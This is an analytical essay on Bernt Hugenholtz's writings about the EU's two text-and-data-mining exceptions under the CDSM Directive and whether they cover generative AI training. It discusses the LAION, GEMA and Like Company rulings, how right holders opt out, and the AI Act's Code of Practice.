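# Bernt Hugenholtz on the EU's Text-and-Data-Mining Exceptions and AI Training

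## The two mining exceptions and Hugenholtz's 2019 verdict on them

Text and data mining, or mining for short, is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Linguists mine texts for grammatical patterns, drug companies mine for research leads, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) copy text and images on a vast scale to train their models. European Union copyright law covers mining in two articles of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive), which each member state has to turn into national law. Article 3, the research exception, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4, the general exception, lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, unless the right holder has expressly reserved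 that use (an "opt-out").

Bernt Hugenholtz, emeritus professor at the University of Amsterdam and former director of its Institute for Information Law, has written about these articles since their adoption. His 1989 doctoral thesis already dealt with copyright in factual data and data collections. He has advised the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Dutch government, and is of counsel at the law firm Brinkhof. Three short texts contain most of what he has written on mining. *The New Copyright Directive*, a July 2019 post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, explains the two articles and ends with a harsh verdict on them. *Kneschke/LAION* (2025) is a Dutch case note on the first European judgment about them. *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht* (2026) is a Dutch article on copyright and the AI Act. The Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires providers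 of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs. Its preamble also links the training of such models to the mining exceptions, which the legislature wrote before chatbots became a mass product.

### Why mining touches copyright

Copyright does not protect facts, so a person may read a thousand articles and write down what they have in common without permission. A computer that does the same usually has to copy the articles first, and often copies them again when it converts them to a uniform format. The EU reproduction right, the exclusive right to authorise copying, covers nearly all of these copies. Under the InfoSoc Directive, the EU's general copyright directive of 2001, it extends to copies "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", in any form, in whole or in part. Mining may also infringe the separate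 EU right that protects databases against the extraction of their contents.

In the 2019 post, Hugenholtz mentions that some scholars had proposed avoiding the problem by reading the reproduction right normatively, so that it covered only uses "of the work as the work". Someone who copies a novel to read or sell it uses the novel as a novel, whereas a program that counts verb forms in ten thousand novels does not. On this reading, most mining would need no exception because it would fall outside the right.

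The legislature took the other course and assumed that miners needed an express exception for legal certainty. The CDSM Directive explains why in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which guide interpretation but are not themselves rules. Existing research exceptions were optional for member states and poorly suited to digital methods. Journal licences could forbid mining even by universities that had paid for access. A mandatory exception for temporary copies already existed, but miners could not be sure of meeting its strict conditions. However, the legislature's choice also disadvantaged miners, because once the law treats mining copies as reproductions, anyone who falls outside an exception needs permission.

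### From one exception to two

According to White and Bogataj Jančič, in a guide to the two articles for library and public-domain groups, the European Commission first wanted to leave mining to market licensing, which it pursued through its 2012 "Licences for Europe" initiative, but changed its mind when it concluded that licensing would hold back data analysis. In its September 2016 proposal, the Commission compared industry self-regulation with three versions of a mandatory exception. The narrowest covered only non-commercial research and the widest was open to everyone. The Commission chose the middle version, which allowed only research organisations to mine for scientific research, even for commercial ends. Heritage institutions were added later, during negotiations between the member states' governments in the Council, although Hugenholtz writes that the proposal already covered them.

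The general exception came out of the same negotiations, and Hugenholtz traces it to a proposal by the Dutch delegation. It appears as Article 3a in the Council of the European Union's consolidated draft of December 2017. In that draft it was optional for member states, covered only temporary copies, and did not apply where the right holder had reserved the use. It was meant for miners whose temporary copies might fail one of the conditions of the older exception. A couple of delegations opposed even this limited provision. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, called it "weak sauce" and objected that right holders could void it by contract or by technical locks.

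Parliament's position of September 2018 still left the provision optional, as IFLA, the international federation of library associations, noted at the time. A Council paper of January 2019 listed the "optional or mandatory nature" of Article 3a among the open points in the closing talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. In early February CREATe, a copyright research centre, reported that the Council Presidency did not support a mandatory exception but wanted to be able to accept one. The deal of 13 February made it mandatory, Agence Europe reported. Hugenholtz credits Parliament with the change, which is consistent with this sequence. The opt-out had been in the text since 2017, so it was not a late concession to publishers.

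### What each exception allows

The final text sets the two exceptions side by side on quite different terms.

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, commercial ones included |
| Lawful access | Subscription, open-access licence, free availability online or other lawful means | Lawfully accessible works, including those freely available online |
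| Opt-out | None | Available to every right holder |
| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including checks on results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Not barred by the Directive |
| Protective measures | Only those necessary for the security and integrity of networks and databases | Also measures to ensure respect for an opt-out |
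| Computer programs | Outside the exception | Within the exception |
| Compensation for right holders | None | None |

Hugenholtz's post correctly concludes that a publisher cannot use its subscription terms to forbid a university to mine, but it cites the wrong article. He writes that Article 7 makes any contract term contrary to Article 5 unenforceable, but Article 5 covers digital teaching, and the research exception he is discussing is Article 3. Article 7(1) protects Articles 3, 5 and 6 from contrary contract terms. The omission of Article 4 matters more than the citation error because, as Quintais (2019) pointed out in a survey of the Directive on the same blog, it is the only one of these exceptions that a contract can override.

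The rule on technical locks extends to both mining exceptions. If right holders do not voluntarily give users a way past the lock, member states must take appropriate measures. Communia doubts that this helps much in practice. Both exceptions are also subject to the three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonably harm right holders.

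The post slightly understates the rule on compensation. Hugenholtz writes that member states "need not" provide it, but under recital 17 they should not. The recital's reasoning is odd. It infers minimal harm because one exception is limited to scientific research, then rules out compensation under the "exceptions", plural. That does not explain why a commercial miner should not pay.

Suppose a publisher of medical journals has validly opted out and also forbids mining in its subscription contracts. Four subscribers want to mine the journals.

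A university lab may go ahead with the mining. The opt-out does not affect it, the contract term is unenforceable, and it may keep its copies in secure storage so that others can check the results. The publisher may limit the rate of downloads if its servers are at risk, but not to sell the lab a mining licence. The lab may work with a company, unless the company controls it in a way that could give the company preferential access to the results. To mine software as well, the lab would have to rely on Article 4 and respect any opt-out, because Article 3 does not mention the right in computer programs.

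Whether a public broadcaster can rely on Article 3 depends on the department. Hugenholtz puts public broadcasters outside the article, which is correct for the organisations as a whole, but Recital 13 counts their archives and publicly accessible libraries as heritage institutions. A broadcaster's archive could therefore mine the journals for a historical study of health reporting, but the opt-out would prevent its newsroom from mining the same articles for a story.

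A drug company that wants to search the articles for unreported side effects can rely only on Article 4, which doesn't apply here because the publisher has opted out. The company can buy a licence or join a university's research project as a private partner. Even if the publisher had not opted out, the contract term would still apply to the company.

Assuming that training a model counts as mining, the AI start-up is in the same legal position as the drug company but a worse practical one. The drug company needs permission from only a few publishers and can negotiate with each. A start-up that gathers text from millions of websites can't do that, so it has to leave out any text whose owners have reserved their rights.

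### The licensing market and the incentive to opt out

Hugenholtz's verdict concerns users like these last two. He argues that by allowing opt-outs, the Directive "creates and legitimizes" a derivative market in which right holders may license mining or refuse it altogether. This leaves commercial miners "at the mercy of the content owners". In the United States, mining is fair use even when done for profit, so AI developers, journalists and commercial laboratories in Europe compete at a disadvantage. He ends by wondering whether innovation would have been "better served without any of the TDM exceptions".

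The first step is sound as a reading of the law, and the legislature intended the result, stating in recital 18 that right holders should remain able to license mining outside the research exception. Policy has since moved further in that direction. A February 2026 report in the European Parliament, which IPPT summarises, proposes better licensing mechanisms and an official register of opt-outs. The Commission was evaluating the whole Directive in June 2026, when Euroconsumers (2026) submitted its response.

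The more owners opt out, the more commercial miners depend on them. Hugenholtz expected that most owners "will have no incentive to prohibit or monetize data mining", unlike firms such as scientific publishers, some of which already sold mining as an extra service. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his verdict that commercial miners are at the mercy of content owners. If most owners don't opt out, Article 4 opens most of the web to commercial mining without payment.

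Many owners have indeed stayed silent, though not for the reason he gave. Heritage institutions, for example, seem more inattentive than indifferent. KVAN, the Dutch archivists' association, warned in April 2026 that many of them still had no explicit policy on mining, so commercial parties may in principle mine their collections.

Elsewhere the incentive to opt out has changed. In 2019 a miner typically took information from a work without affecting its market, while a chatbot may now answer the question that would have brought a reader to the site. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues examined robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid, on the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Full restrictions covered about 5 percent of the text, but about 28 percent of the most actively maintained and important sources.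 Opting out has also become easy. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, reported in July 2025 that over a million customers had used its one-click option to block AI crawlers.

These figures count blocked crawlers, and not every block is a valid opt-out under Article 4(3). They still suggest that Hugenholtz was right about most owners but wrong about those who matter most to an AI developer. If anything, his worry about dependence is more justified now than when he wrote about it.

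### The comparison with the United States

The American premise had good support for mining as people understood it in 2019. Samuelson (2018), a copyright scholar at Berkeley, relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google had copied millions of books for a search tool and won on fair use, the open-ended American defence for certain unlicensed uses. The ruling did not confine mining to scientific research. Samuelson added that Japan allowed mining regardless of who did it. She expected European firms to move mining abroad, foreign firms to invest elsewhere and talented researchers to leave, and she feared that start-ups would be unable to get licences on reasonable terms. Her column covered only the research exception, but a firm facing an opt-out is in much the same position.

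Training a generative model is a harder case for fair use than building a search tool, because the model's output may compete with the works it was trained on. Hugenholtz no longer treats the answer under US law as settled. His 2026 article calls the question "contested" (*omstreden* in the Dutch), says it occupies many American judges, and notes that the US statute has no special rule on mining.

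The first-instance rulings of 2025 support his view. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm and that training without permission would often be unlawful. A Delaware federal court had earlier rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a start-up had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool.

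So the American advantage is real but smaller and less certain than described in the post. A US right holder cannot end fair use with a line of code on a website, which helps developers considerably. But a developer in the EU can check for an opt-out before copying, while an American one may have to wait for a court to weigh its particular use. Hugenholtz and Samuelson argue from incentives and offer no measurements of whether any of this has slowed European innovation. The same is true of optimists such as EARE (2019), an alliance for research access to data, which predicted that the mandatory general exception would strengthen European AI and help it compete with the US, Japan and China.

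### Would miners have been freer without the exceptions?

Hugenholtz's closing thought is the weakest part of his verdict, because Article 4 takes away no existing freedom. The CDSM Directive leaves intact the exception for temporary copies and any research exceptions already in national law. A commercial miner is therefore better off where rightsholders have not opted out, and roughly where it would have been without Article 4 if they have.

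The judgment that Hugenholtz later annotated shows how little the older exception helped miners. LAION, a German non-profit, had downloaded images to check whether they matched their captions, and then published a dataset of links and descriptions. The Hamburg court, whose reasoning *Kneschke/LAION* reprints, held that the exception for temporary copies did not cover the download of a photograph. The copy was not transient, because LAION had not shown how long it kept the files and had itself programmed their deletion. It was not incidental either, because LAION had deliberately fetched the image to analyse it. Much large-scale mining works this way. LAION won only because the research exception covered it, and without the Directive it would have needed a suitable exception in national law.

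The thought can still be defended on the ground that, had the legislature done nothing, courts might in time have adopted the narrower reproduction right, limited to uses of the work as a work. That would have left everyone free to mine, with no opt-out for rightsholders. By enacting exceptions, the legislature confirmed that mining copies need one, which made such a ruling much less likely. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026) still argues that mining copies may fall outside the reproduction right in international copyright law. But the EU definition of reproduction expressly includes temporary and partial copies, so a court would have had to read a large exclusion into it. It seems more likely that commercial miners would have spent those years without any exception.

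## Whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining

Hugenholtz wrote in his 2019 post that much AI development depends on text and data mining, but he did not discuss generative models, which produce new text or images on request. Article 4 helps developers of these models only if training them counts as mining in the legal sense.

A developer first downloads works and turns them into a dataset. A program then trains a neural network on the dataset, for example by having the network predict the next word of a text, and after each prediction slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After a vast number of adjustments, the parameters reflect regularities in the works, and the network can produce new text. The developer copies works to build the dataset and again during training. Some trained models can also reproduce a work from the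 dataset almost word for word.

Training fits most of the definition of mining in Article 2(2) of the CDSM Directive, since the process is automatic and the parameters record patterns. But the definition also requires that the purpose be to generate information, and it is unclear whether training meets that requirement. A developer who trains a chatbot wants a machine that writes and may never look at the patterns inside it, unlike a linguist who counts verb forms to learn about verbs.

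### The LAION case

The first European judgment on the mining exceptions concerned a photograph that Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, offered through a stock agency. The agency displayed a watermarked preview on its website, which LAION downloaded in the second half of 2021 while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. According to *Kneschke/LAION*, LAION started from an existing collection of links and descriptions by Common Crawl, an American foundation that gathers web data. LAION then used software, apparently OpenAI's CLIP, to compare each downloaded picture with its description, and dropped the pairs that did not match.

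On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim under the German research exception, § 60d of the Copyright Act, which Hugenholtz's note misprints as § 60a. Building the dataset had not in itself produced any knowledge, but the court read "scientific research" broadly enough to include preparatory work aimed at later discoveries. It was satisfied that LAION had such an aim because LAION gave the dataset away to everyone, including researchers. It did not matter that commercial developers might also use the dataset, or that some of LAION's members also worked for such companies. According to the translation in *The case of LAION* (Pesch 2025), the court also held that Kneschke had the burden of proving that a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results.

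Companies that train on the dataset must still respect opt-outs, even if a non-profit built it under Article 3. The published dataset contains links and no images, so a company has to download the pictures again, and these new copies need their own exception. For a commercial developer that exception is Article 4, which doesn't cover works whose rightholders have opted out.

LAION does not develop models itself, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta. Hugenholtz therefore wrote that the LAION case was not "the great copyright-versus-AI case" (translated from the Dutch) that Europe had been waiting for. In a footnote, he mentioned a likelier candidate, a lawsuit that the German music collecting society GEMA had announced against OpenAI. He found the court's remarks on Article 4 more interesting than its decision, although the court did not need them to reach its result.

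The court considered the download to be mining because comparing a picture with its caption yields information about a correlation, namely whether the two match. This reasoning gives little guidance on generative models, and in paragraph 68 the court expressly left open whether AI training as a whole falls under the general exception.

### Does training take more than information?

The best-known case for a narrow reading is a 2024 study by Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober, commissioned by the Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' organisations. The copyright scholar Schack argued similarly. They argue that mining extracts hidden information from works, and that copyright does not protect this information anyway. Training, in their view, also uses the expression, such as an author's choice and order of words, because a model has to learn how people write to write well itself.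 Dornis and Stober describe this as a difference between semantics and syntax. Schack adds that the developer ultimately wants to make identical or similar products that compete with the originals. All three also argue that the legislature did not have this use in mind in 2019, so courts should read the exception more narrowly than its wording suggests.

The Hamburg court doubted that "information hidden in the data" can be clearly separated from "the content of the intellectual creation" once a work is digital. This is a weak answer to the narrow reading, since copyright depends on telling facts from expression, and courts do so regularly. A better answer is that ordinary mining already analyses expression. The verb forms a linguist studies are part of how authors express themselves, and a program that identifies an anonymous writer by style examines almost nothing but expression. If these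 uses are mining, training cannot fall outside the definition merely because it also draws on expression. The narrow reading is more persuasive about the result, because a study of style produces a finding about texts, while a trained language model produces more texts.

On competing products, the court replied that Schack had conflated three steps: creating a dataset, training a network on it and using the trained network to generate content. Someone compiling a dataset cannot foresee how well the training will go or what the model will later produce, so the court found a general hope of generating content too uncertain a basis for judging the first step. This reasoning is a good defence for LAION but much less help to a company that takes all three steps itself and plans to build a chatbot from the start.

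The court was also not persuaded by the argument that nobody had foreseen generative AI. It reasoned that the performance of the networks had mainly changed since 2019, and less the way people collected data for them. Common Crawl had been building its database since 2008. Dornis and Stober themselves accept that creating a dataset before training may well be covered. Hugenholtz's 2019 post partly supports the court, because it shows that a specialist reading the new Directive already connected mining with AI. But it does not show that anyone had considered models whose output competes with the works they were trained on.

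### Recital 105 and the AI Act

The court's other argument was based on the AI Act. Because Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy on opt-outs, the court concluded that the legislature had "undoubtedly" placed the creation of training datasets under Article 4 of the Directive. The German government had taken the same view when it transposed the Directive in 2021.

In his 2025 note Hugenholtz reports this reasoning as the court's and does not say whether he agrees. He freely criticises other parts of the judgment, so he may have had no strong objection to this one, but he does not endorse it. In his 2026 article he makes the claim himself, writing that the European legislature settles (*trancheert*) whether the mining exceptions apply to training in recital 105 of the AI Act. He adds, citing the Frankfurt professor Alexander Peukert, that the duty to respect opt-outs would be meaningless if Article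 4 did not cover training.

The recital's wording is more cautious. It states that developing large generative models requires vast amounts of text, images and other data, and that developers may use mining techniques extensively to gather and analyse this content. They need permission unless an exception applies. This wording does not make every step of training a form of mining, so a defender of the narrow reading could accept it and still hold that Article 4 covers only the collection and preparation of data.

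The duty would still have a purpose on that reading, because a provider would have to respect opt-outs when collecting works, which is when its crawlers come across them. The argument is stronger as an appeal to common sense, since it would be strange to let developers build huge training datasets under detailed rules and then forbid them to train on those datasets. The provision's history supports the same conclusion. According to Hugenholtz, EU policymakers long assumed that the 2019 mining rules were sufficient for AI, and the copyright duty was added to the Act late, on Parliament's proposal and at the urging of right holders. If lawmakers responded to right holders by telling developers to honour opt-outs, they presumably believed that developers may train where there is no opt-out.

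Such a belief may not fix the meaning of a directive from 2019, and Hugenholtz's own article supplies a reason for doubt. Discussing recital 106, on models trained abroad, he cites settled case law of the Court of Justice under which a recital has no effect if no operative provision expresses it. Recital 105 has more support, because Article 53(1)(c) of the Act refers to Article 4(3) of the Directive. But Hugenholtz stresses that this duty belongs to administrative law and not to copyright, and he quotes recital 108, under which the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules. The EU legislature could also have amended the definition of mining, but did not. Its later understanding is good evidence of how the two laws fit together, but "settles" is too strong, because the Court still has to interpret the Directive.

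Hugenholtz also goes further than his source when he cites case law. He writes that in both LAION and the later GEMA case the judges held that AI companies can rely on the mining provisions. In LAION, the Hamburg court said this only about making datasets. His 2025 note follows the judgment closely but omits paragraph 68, although the journal prints it a few pages earlier. Others also read the ruling broadly. According to the editorial headnotes to Pesch's translation, the exceptions do not exclude copying for machine learning training, but according to the introduction, the decision concerns only the preparation of datasets.

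### Memorised lyrics

GEMA's action was much closer to the case Hugenholtz had been waiting for, since OpenAI does train models. GEMA sued OpenAI for using song lyrics by nine German artists to train ChatGPT without a licence. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court found that OpenAI infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The court held that the mining exception covered neither, because training models that can reproduce works goes beyond mere analysis. The ruling is a first-instance decision and can be appealed.

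In a footnote to his claim about recital 105, Hugenholtz reports the Munich court's view that the freedom to mine does not allow models to "memorise" (*memoriseren*) the works used to train them. The point deserves more prominence, because it limits what a developer gains by establishing that training counts as mining. Article 4 permits copies for mining, and only for as long as the mining requires. If a model still contains a song's lyrics after training, the developer has a copy that it no longer needs for analysis.

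The ruling also makes the distinction between information and expression easier to apply, because one can test whether a network returns a song's lyrics by entering a prompt and comparing two texts. Claims about what the network has "learned" from the song quickly become speculative. A critic who fears that training takes expression can cite the memorised song as proof, while a defender of Article 4 can answer that models do not retain such a copy of most works.

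This compromise is awkward for developers because they cannot tell in advance exactly which works a model will memorise, although popular texts that recur across the web are the most likely. Filtering duplicates and blocking outputs can reduce the problem. However, if the law treats memorised text inside the model as a copy, blocking outputs does not remove that copy. Hugenholtz notes that signatories of the Code of Practice promise safeguards against outputs that reproduce training content in infringing ways, and that this commitment goes further than Article 4.

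### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company*

The question reached the Court of Justice after Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot. Like Company claims that Google trained the underlying models on its articles, and that the chatbot reproduced them and made them available to users between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the separate EU right that press publishers have over the online use of their publications. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that the hearing on 10 March 2026 was the Court's first on generative AI and copyright.

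Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General gives the Court independent advice that does not bind it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish-language press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he regards the training questions as hypothetical and inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In any case, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

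Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, answers the questions but warns that on the hypothetical matters he will "sometimes express a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. In his view, training a language model involves acts of reproduction. This conflicts with an older proposal, which Hugenholtz mentioned in 2019, to keep such copies outside the reproduction right. But Szpunar concludes that Article 4 generally permits the copying. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that the right holder must not have opted out and that the developer must have lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and any circumvention of technical protection.

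Szpunar's analysis is the strongest support so far for Hugenholtz's conclusion, though it supports his reasoning less strongly. Szpunar interprets the exception through its text, context and purpose, which he would hardly need to do if a recital had already settled the question. He also discusses the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. The distinction matters after the Munich ruling, because a developer may be allowed to make the training copies and still be liable for a copy that remains in the model.

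Szpunar is less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages in real time and use them to compose a reply. He advises that this may infringe the publishers' right if the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of an article's expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. Merely relating the facts is permitted. The distinction between facts and expression, which the Hamburg court found unclear in a dataset, therefore becomes central once there is an answer to compare with an article.

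The judges are now deliberating. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will rule on the model's answers but not on its training, and the first judgment on generative AI from the EU's highest court will leave open whether Article 4 covers training. National courts could still adopt his reasoning or refer the question again.

Scholars are still divided. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an article on the Hungarian reference, accepts that training may involve reproduction but questions whether the mining exception extends to generative uses. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, is more worried about the consequences of a hasty ruling. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that Europe could end up with a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while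 the problems of creators' consent and pay remain unsolved.

### The three-step test

Even if training is mining, the exception must still pass the three-step test. Right holders may have a more promising argument under this test than under the definition of mining, because the test directly concerns the harm they fear. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) explains that the steps are cumulative and that courts must take them in order. A use that conflicts with the normal exploitation of works therefore fails, even if it is otherwise reasonable.

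The Hamburg court found no such conflict. LAION had copied pictures only to check descriptions and compile a dataset, and nothing suggested that this reduced what photographers could earn from their works. Content from models trained on the dataset might one day compete with human authors, but the court thought this too uncertain to count against the dataset. It added that anyone might later use the results of mining to train a model, so counting this possibility would ultimately prohibit all mining.

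This last step is too broad. A court can consider competition when a developer copies works to build a text or image generator and disregard it when a hospital mines journals for side effects, because the purpose is known in both cases. And by the time someone sues the developer of a finished chatbot, the parties can try to measure its effect on the market. The Hamburg reasoning therefore does not extend to OpenAI or Google, even though it was sufficient for LAION.

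Szpunar went further and applied the test to training itself. He concluded that training is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation and does not unreasonably prejudice right holders. The last two conclusions depend at least partly on disputed facts about markets. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 market premises in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. His criticism is mainly about news publishers and chatbot answers, but the same doubt applies to training. An owner who can withhold works and negotiate a price has some protection against a model that competes with those works. If crawlers miss the reservation, or a site loses readers by refusing them, that protection is much weaker, and it is harder to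 say that the exception causes no unreasonable harm.

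## Who may opt out, and in what form

Under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, the general exception applies only if right holders have not "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. Under Recital 18, which is stricter, only machine-readable means are appropriate for such content, "including metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be enough.

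The article lists machine-readable means as one example of how to reserve rights in online works, but under the recital they are the only option. Germany adopted the stricter version in § 44b(3) of its Copyright Act, so a reservation for works online takes effect only in machine-readable form. Neither the Directive nor the German provision explains who counts as a right holder or how easily a machine must be able to read the reservation.

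In his 2019 Wolters Kluwer post, Hugenholtz quoted both EU texts and concluded that right holders could effectively prohibit commercial mining by adding robots.txt-type metadata to their content. He did not say that other forms were invalid or comment on the recital's mention of terms and conditions.

That mention mattered in the LAION case, where the reservation was a clause in the photo agency's terms of use. The clause forbade visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose. Because LAION won under the research exception, which has no opt-out, the Hamburg Regional Court's remarks on the clause are not binding. Hugenholtz rejects two of them in his case note.

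### Whether a licensee may opt out

Robert Kneschke had not written the clause. He still owned his photograph but had given the agency a non-exclusive licence to it, with the right to sublicense. According to *Kneschke/LAION*, the court nevertheless counted the agency as a right holder, because the term also covers those who derive their rights from the author. The court thought Kneschke could probably rely on the agency's reservation too, since in practice the agency decided who could use the picture and how.

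Hugenholtz objects that, although the Directive never defines "right holder", it uses the term throughout for owners of copyright and related rights, not licensees. He adds that a licensee should not be able to opt out against the author's will. In his view, a licensee may opt out only if the author or "real" right holder (translated from the Dutch) has authorised it.

Suppose a photographer wants open-source developers to train on her pictures, but her agency's terms forbid all bots. On the court's reading, the agency has taken her pictures out of the general exception without asking her. Because the agency's licence is non-exclusive, she can still give developers permission herself, and she can publish the pictures on her own website. But Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, not to copies at a particular address, so a developer who finds the same picture on her site can't tell whether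 the agency's reservation applies there too. Under Hugenholtz's rule, the agency's reservation has no effect without her authorisation, so the developer would not have this doubt.

His rule would help her less in practice, because a crawler that obeys the agency's robots.txt file will skip her pictures whether or not the agency had the right to reserve them. The agency may also block crawlers simply to protect its servers.

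The rule is harder to apply to a photographer who opposes mining and whose agency has forbidden it without consulting him. Hugenholtz accepts that the agency undoubtedly acted partly in Kneschke's interest. If authorisation had to be explicit, such a photographer could lose his protection because an old agency contract did not mention mining, and the miner would benefit from a gap in a contract it had never seen. Hugenholtz does not say whether authorisation can be implied. If it can, his rule and the court's lead to the same result for Kneschke.

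His reading of "right holder" also fits German law badly. German authors cannot sell their copyright, only grant rights to use the work, so even a publisher with exclusive worldwide rights is formally a licensee. It would be strange if such a publisher could not opt out, given that the Directive is meant to let right holders license mining. A Munich judgment of 31 July 2026, published in the Bavarian legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2026), concerns a similar position in music. The claimant had acquired exclusive rights to use musical works in AI systems, including for training, and had declared a mining reservation for its repertoire. Authors who transfer such rights have plainly also handed over the decision about mining. The case is easy to resolve under Hugenholtz's authorisation test but not under his distinction between owners and licensees.

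On appeal, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) came closer to Hugenholtz's position. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), when a photographer markets his pictures through an agency, the agency's reservation must be attributed to him as the right holder. The law firm CMS explains in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* that photographers who sell through a stock agency agree to distribution on the agency's terms. The court thus based the agency's power on the photographer's consent, as Hugenholtz wanted, but found that consent in the ordinary agency relationship. A photographer who welcomes mining would therefore still have to negotiate different terms or find another agency.

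### Website terms in ordinary language

LAION objected that nobody could have written the clause with the new German exception in mind, but the Regional Court found this irrelevant. The court also rejected the argument that a reservation for a whole website is too general to be express. If the court is right, many old clauses against scraping work as opt-outs, provided they meet the requirement of form.

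The court equated "machine-readable" with "machine-understandable" and was inclined to accept a reservation written only in ordinary language, though it acknowledged that most legal writers disagreed. In its view, whether a machine can understand such a text depends on the technology available when the miner uses the work. The court relied on the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs, which includes identifying them with "state-of-the-art technologies". It reasoned that these must include AI that understands written text. It also found it contradictory to let firms build ever better language models under the exception without expecting them to use existing models to find opt-outs.

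Critics of this reading pointed to the EU's open data directive, which associates machine readability with data that software can easily recognise. The court replied that the directive obliges public bodies to share information, whereas Article 4(3) balances the interests of miners and right holders. Miners therefore cannot insist on the format that is simplest for them.

Hugenholtz is not convinced by the court's view that an opt-out in ordinary language can count as machine-readable. He concedes that an advanced language model could interpret a legal text, but says the bots that crawl websites on a large scale are very simple programs without AI. He also cites the second draft of the Code of Practice, which uses robots.txt as the model for a machine-readable opt-out. Under that draft, signatories would also make proportionate efforts to respect other machine-readable reservations, but crawlers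 would not have to recognise opt-outs in ordinary language. He concludes that the court's view is far removed from developing market practice.

He is right about current practice, but that doesn't settle what right holders may do under the Directive. If the abilities of existing crawlers determined which opt-outs were valid, miners could weaken the opt-out by keeping their crawlers simple. The crawler itself also doesn't need to understand legal language, because a developer could have a separate program find a website's terms, use a language model to check whether they forbid mining, and give the crawler a list of sites to avoid. The model would need to process the terms only once per site and again when they changed.

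Recital 18 is a further difficulty for Hugenholtz because it lists terms and conditions among machine-readable means. His case note does not mention this, although he had quoted the passage in 2019. He could reply that terms qualify only if they are also written in code. That reading is possible, since the recital's word "including" may describe where a machine-readable reservation can appear. But website terms are normally prose, and a legislature thinking only of coded signals would have had little reason to mention them alongside metadata.

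The court's point about language models has a weakness too. Article 4 applies to everyone who mines, including a small company that searches product reviews and has never built a language model. The effort the court expects of a large AI developer may be unreasonable for that company. If the required effort depended on the miner, the same clause could be a valid opt-out against Google but not against the small company. Cheap access to language models has made this objection less serious than it was in 2021, but it still matters for a miner that has to check millions of sites.

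The terms are still hard to find and interpret. LAION worked from a list of image addresses, and the agency's clause was on a separate page about usage. A program that fetches a picture directly from its address does not load that page, but it can easily find a robots.txt file, which always has the same name and place on a website. The clause also prohibited "indexing" for any purpose, which, taken literally, would exclude the ordinary search engines that a business selling pictures presumably wants to attract. A lawyer would ask what the agency meant, but a program that has to decide automatically about millions of sites needs clearer terms. These difficulties are a better argument for coded opt-outs than the simplicity of today's bots.

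### What the final Code of Practice requires

The final Code appeared in July 2025, after Hugenholtz wrote his note, and measure 1.3 largely confirms his description of the practice. Signatories that crawl the web commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also commit to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols, such as metadata attached to a file or a web address. These protocols must either have been adopted by a standards organisation or be technically workable, widely used by right holders and generally agreed in EU-level discussions. The measure does not commit signatories to reading website terms with a language model.

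Measure 1.3 also states that right holders can still opt out in any appropriate manner. A signatory can therefore comply with the measure and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid reservation in another form. This makes the Code good evidence of what large developers are prepared to do, but much weaker evidence of what Article 4(3) means.

### The appeal ruling of December 2025

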